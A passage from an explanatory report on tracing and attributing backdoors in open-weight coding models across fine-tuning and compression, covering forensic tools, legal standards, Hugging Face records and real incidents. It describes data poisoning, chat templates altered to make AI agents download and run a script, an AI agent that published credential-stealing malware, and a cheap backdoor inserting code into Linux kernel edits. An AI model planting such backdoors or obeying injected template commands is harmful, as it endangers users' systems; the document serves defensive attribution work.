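Clean models can have natural trojans, so a model can write insecure code on a particular cue even though nobody planned it. A contractor may also have supplied poisoned files without knowing they were poisoned. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who puts poisoned files in public code projects and makes the projects look popular. A contractor who copied from such a project would be a victim, even though the contractor's signature would be on the delivery.

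Disguised code can help to distinguish an attack from an accident. A programmer who only wanted to fill in a web page would have no reason to assemble the template library's name one character at a time, as in one of the attacks that Gao and colleagues tested. But the contractor might still have collected the code from someone else's security research.

Undisguised files are more ambiguous. Suppose that 5% of a contractor's files contain the unsafe call, but all 20 files with a certain comment do. If the files were independent, the chance of all 20 containing the call would be 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. But if the contractor wrote one careless function, comment included, and pasted it into 20 files, the pattern would be unsurprising. B should check for copying before drawing any conclusion from the number. If the contractor had also delivered safe versions of the same files without the comment,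 that would be more suspicious, since the model must learn that contrast for a backdoor to work.

A contractor may be at fault without intending harm, for example by breaking a promise to check the code. btw.media assigns responsibility for the XZ Utils backdoor partly according to what each party could have prevented. It mainly blames the malicious account, but it also says Linux distributors have a duty to check the release archives against the public code. By the same reasoning, B might owe D compensation for failing to inspect its training data, even if B never found out who poisoned it.

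### How analysts and courts judge such evidence

Intelligence agencies face the same gaps when they attribute cyberattacks, and they attach a confidence level to the conclusions they publish. A 2018 guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines three levels.

| Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| High | Beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative |
| Moderate | Clear and convincing, with only circumstantial support for alternatives |
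| Low | More than half points one way, but there are significant gaps |

The analysts combine several kinds of evidence, including the attackers' habits, the computers they used, their malicious software, their likely aims and information from outside sources. Traceback provides only evidence comparable to the malicious software. By these definitions, a single CodeTracer match with 33% precision would not support even low confidence that the file was poisoned. A trigger that works reliably in B's release but not in A's model, together with 20 matching files from one contractor and a successful retraining test, could support high confidence about the files, though confidence that the contractor meant harm could still be low.

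A dispute from July 2025 shows what happens when a technical accusation appears without this context. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and published a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before anyone showed that unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7. The analysis disappeared from its public page, and no neutral party could repeat it.

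Bin Adil and Aamir designed their ancestry tool with that dispute in mind. It prints the scores of unrelated models beside each result and declares a match only when it estimates the probability at 90% or more. It reports anything between 50% and 90% as unresolved. If a measurement is unavailable, the tool substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that a gap cannot count as evidence of descent. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with similar but unrelated models. If those comparisons were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence. The tool calculates its probabilities with a formula fitted to artificial models, so a reported 90% may not be exactly right for real ones.

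In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the judge may consider the method's known or potential error rate, whether anyone has tested it, whether standards govern its use, whether other experts have reviewed it, and how widely the field accepts it. The side offering the evidence must also show that its expert applied the method reliably to the case.

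Traceback methods are well tested, since researchers have tried them on thousands of bad outputs whose cause they knew, but the error rates don't transfer from one case to another. An expert who quoted the 99.5% precision of Poison Forensics in a dispute over a coding assistant would be badly wrong if the true figure were nearer the 4% from Gao and colleagues' test. B could get a more relevant figure by planting poisoned files in a copy of its own data and giving the copy to investigators without telling them which files were planted.

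The opposing side will also want to repeat the analysis. CodeTracer normally uses GPT-4.1, which its owner can withdraw, but Gao and colleagues also tested it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that both sides could keep. That version missed at most 4% of the poisoned files. The paper doesn't report how many clean files this version wrongly flagged, which a wrongly accused contractor would most need to know.

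Even if a court admits the evidence, B would have to show in most civil disputes that its claim is more likely true than not. A CodeTracer match falls short of that standard because only one in three is correct, but odds of 45 to 1 would be ample to show that a particular file was poisoned. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, usually including proof of who acted and what they intended. Prosecutors would need evidence such as login records, payments or messages to prove that.

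Outside court, B can match its response to the strength of the evidence. If accusing an innocent contractor is *L* times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty one, B should accuse only when the probability of guilt exceeds

$$\frac{L}{1+L}$$

An *L* of 9 gives a threshold of 90%, and an *L* of 99 gives 99%. Quietly holding back a contractor's files for a week does little harm if the contractor is innocent, so one match in three may be enough to justify it, but publishing the contractor's name could end a career.

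## What investigators can do with open-weight models today

If B were a supplier under contract, D could demand its data and logs. With open-weight models, D usually has only what other developers chose to publish. The table compares four cases, from the weights alone to a fully open project such as OLMo. OLMo's developer, the American research institute Ai2, releases the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished model. We assume in all four cases that D kept the input that produced its one bad output.

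| | Weights only | Weights and a named base | Weights and saved versions | Weights, versions and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a backdoor? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Which stage carries it? | No | The base, or something after it | Often | Often |
| Which data taught it? | No | Its topic at most | Its topic at most | Sometimes |
| Which account supplied it? | Only the file's publisher | Only the two publishers | The publisher of the suspect version | The data's supplier, if recorded |
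| Which person is to blame? | No | No | No | No |
| Main method | Search for a trigger | Test the base and subtract it | Run the bad input through every version | Search the data, then retrain without the suspects |
| Largest relevant test | 14 billion weights, fixed payload | 32 billion weights, no triggers | About 7 billion weights | 8 million fine-tuning files |

The bottom row flatters the methods, because none of these tests involved a real chain of developers.

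Knowing a model's stated base helps only if it is correct. The ancestry tool by Bin Adil and Aamir can check this in about two minutes, because it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights. In a test with eight candidate parents, it ranked the right one first for all 13 models. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a blended model. For one blend, the developer had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for three parents, and the tool's estimates were each within 0.011 of those figures. But the tool needs a list of candidate parents.

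Compression also makes tracing harder for D, because rounding weights to 4 bits introduces errors about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning. D can still use the tool to identify the parent model, but not to determine whether C only compressed B's model or also trained it a little. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents another ancestry test, but it cannot show which of two related models came first.

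If the training data is public, D can search it for the source of the backdoor. OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in 2025, takes a few seconds to search about 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for exact matches with a model's output. It can miss a poisoned example that shares no long phrase with the bad output. The data must also be public at every stage of training. If B fine-tuned OLMo on private examples, D could search only A's training data.

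### What Hugging Face records

Most models on Hugging Face come with too little information for anything beyond the first column. Of the 1.92 million models there in August 2025, 29.6% had a base model listed and 7.1% had their training data sets listed, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). Some of the models with no base model listed were not built from one. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the listings are correct.

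Popular models have somewhat better records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that 39% named a data set. The study used software to turn each model's page into a bill of materials and score its completeness out of 100. The average was 54, which includes 20 points for basic fields that every model passed. The part covering topics such as data, limitations and intended use averaged below 20%.

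Developers often drop even the records they must legally pass on. Common open-source licences require anyone who redistributes a work to keep its copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues looked at data sets and models that came with proper notices. Only 28% of the models trained on those data sets kept the data set's notice, and only 6% of the applications built on those models kept the model's. Developers would probably drop a voluntary note about where B's examples came from at least as often.

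Signatures are even rarer in the available counts. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that outsiders could not easily check such signatures themselves because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. Some smaller catalogues have gone further. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA signs every version of every model it hosts in its own catalogue and that Google's Kaggle has adopted the same signing standard.

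### Can anyone check a compressed copy?

Signatures alone cannot show that C's compressed file is a faithful copy of the original. Someone has to repeat the compression and get the same result.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether compressed models come with enough information to do this, using the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. After excluding two that contained no model, they found that none of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed. For 148, the original weights and any calibration file (statistics showing which weights matter most) were publicly available, but the details of the software build were not.

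They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories using only what the publisher had disclosed, and got one right. The publisher had left out two small details: how many bits each grid of weights received and a compiler setting that affects rounding. With both details, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced the weights in seven of the eight files on a standard PC processor. Compression gave identical results every time on the same machine with the same software, but different processors could round differently.

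C has to publish the calibration file itself rather than just name the text it was computed from. Liu and Tsai recomputed a calibration file from the same text and got values that differed by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 weight grids after compression.

An exact match would clear C but not B, whose weights could still contain a backdoor. A near match is less useful. Liu and Tsai could distinguish ordinary rounding differences from widespread tampering, but their statistical test missed a small, targeted edit.

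### Malicious files found in public

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change. Other scanners on the site look for code hidden in file formats that can run a program when a user loads a model. These checks are suited to finding harmful code packaged with a model, which Microsoft treats as ordinary malware, but they are not designed to find behaviour that the model learned in training.

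The confirmed incidents involve malicious files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models from two accounts. Users had downloaded these models 2,428 times. Three of them contained altered chat templates that told AI agents to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the trigger was the phrase "What is". The altered templates were working backdoors of the kind that Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated in the laboratory.

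The other two models had a remote-control program attached to the end of the file, where the software that runs models never reads. At first the program did nothing. On 26 November, the account changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program. Investigators could identify the account and the exact date of the change, but they have not publicly named a person.

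In a larger incident in May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached Hugging Face's list of trending models. It showed more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The malware was in a separate program that users had to run.

In a third case, investigators learned more about the attacker because of a mistake. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes a fake Llama model, published by an AI agent in November 2026, that stole passwords. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine that had made it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including a database password and the name of the AI model behind the agent. Malware that steals data has to send it somewhere, which gives investigators a trail to follow,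 but a coding assistant that writes a security hole leaves no such trail because it doesn't send data to anyone.

### Has anyone found a learned backdoor in the wild?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a malicious backdoor learned in a model's weights. PoisonGPT, an altered model that spread a false claim, was a demonstration by security researchers, though Mada cites it in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* as evidence that such attacks have already happened. Düzgün's scan looked for altered templates and hidden data, so it could not have found a learned backdoor. Because detection methods often fail on realistic payloads, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist.

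The security company CrowdStrike reported an ambiguous case in November 2025. It found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary tests. The figure rose to about 27% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planted this behaviour, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

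The increase is also much smaller than planted triggers usually produce. But without DeepSeek's training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was a side effect or deliberate.

### What a model's country of origin shows

Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, and people everywhere build on them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to March 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026). Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. The share of downloads going to models from independent developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and many of those developers compress or adapt other people's models.

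Learning that a backdoored model descends from Qwen gives D very little evidence about who planted the backdoor. If attackers with no connection to China chose their base models in proportion to downloads, about 41% of their backdoors would end up in descendants of Chinese models.

Mada added the same backdoor to two coding models from Alibaba, two from American companies and one from a Canadian company. The training took at most a few hours and cost about $30. Afterwards, all five models inserted an unwanted line whenever they edited code from the Linux kernel, but not when they edited other code. An investigator who judged by origin would have blamed the companies that released the models for backdoors that one person had added. D would learn more from testing the original Qwen release than from knowing where it came from.

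Some organisations restrict Chinese models anyway. They don't need to prove that a particular model has a backdoor, because rejecting a supplier takes much weaker evidence than accusing one. Whoever pretrains a model has the best opportunity to hide something in it, and outsiders cannot audit pretraining without the data. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support state intelligence work. If something went wrong, a court in Europe or the United States would struggle to obtain a Chinese company's training logs.

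These are reasonable grounds for caution in a defence ministry, especially if another model would do the job nearly as well. They are weaker grounds for some existing bans. In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several US states barred DeepSeek from government devices, largely because its app sends data to servers in China. A model running on the user's own computers doesn't have to send data anywhere.

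A ban based on origin also wouldn't stop C from adding the same adapter to an American model. Because so many developers don't name the base model they used, an organisation that bans Qwen may still be using a descendant of it under another name, and would need an ancestry test to enforce the ban.

### Who must keep records and who pays for harm

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data and to document the model, although most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

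For a given model, the computing needed for full training is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If A trained its model on 10 trillion tokens, B would have to fine-tune it on about 3.3 trillion to pass the threshold. Fine-tuning on 80,000 code files would fall far short, and so would training an adapter for 14 minutes. Almost everyone in B's or C's position can therefore avoid a provider's duty to keep records. The rule spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing someone uses is a poor measure of their ability to add a backdoor.

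Liability for harm follows different rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone or damages a consumer's property or data, and the claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Someone hurt by D's product could therefore claim against D without finding out who planted the backdoor.

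Courts must also presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as the law requires, which gives D a reason to keep good records. D might then try to recover the money from B or C, but it would need to know which of them was responsible. The directive does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a business, so a hobbyist in C's position would probably owe nothing under it.

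The US Congress has not settled the matter. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares three major proposals, none of which is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators at a laboratory such as A could help preserve evidence about pretraining, but they would probably not reach a small company like B or a volunteer like C. The liability rule would also have to specify which developer is liable for a backdoor when several have changed the model.

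### The cheapest measures and what they cost

Many of the records D lacked would have cost very little to keep. The storage costs below assume a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte per month.

| Who | Measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sign each release | One command |
| A | Keep 100 intermediate versions of a 7-billion-weight model | About $30 a month |
| B | Keep its copy of A's model | About 30 cents a month |
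| B | Keep its examples and a list of who supplied each one | Little storage, but a duty to protect the data |
| C | Publish the adapter, merge settings, calibration file and build details | A few extra files |
| D | Keep the exact file it ran, with logs of inputs and outputs | About 10 cents a month for the file; more for logs, which may contain customers' secrets |

Checking a signature also takes one command, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. C could make its compressed file easier to reproduce by changing the compiler setting that affects rounding. In Liu and Tsai's test on one small model, the change raised perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

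Hugging Face could do the most about chat templates. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 different templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. Software could shorten this by first setting aside templates that match a model maker's official one. After the initial review, reviewers would only have to read new templates. A review like this might have caught the altered templates that Düzgün found.

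The site could also start with its most popular models, since the top 200 account for almost half of all downloads. An ancestry check takes two minutes, so checking all 200 would take less than seven hours. Obscure adapters like the one C merged would not be on that list, so C should save a copy of that adapter before its maker deletes it.
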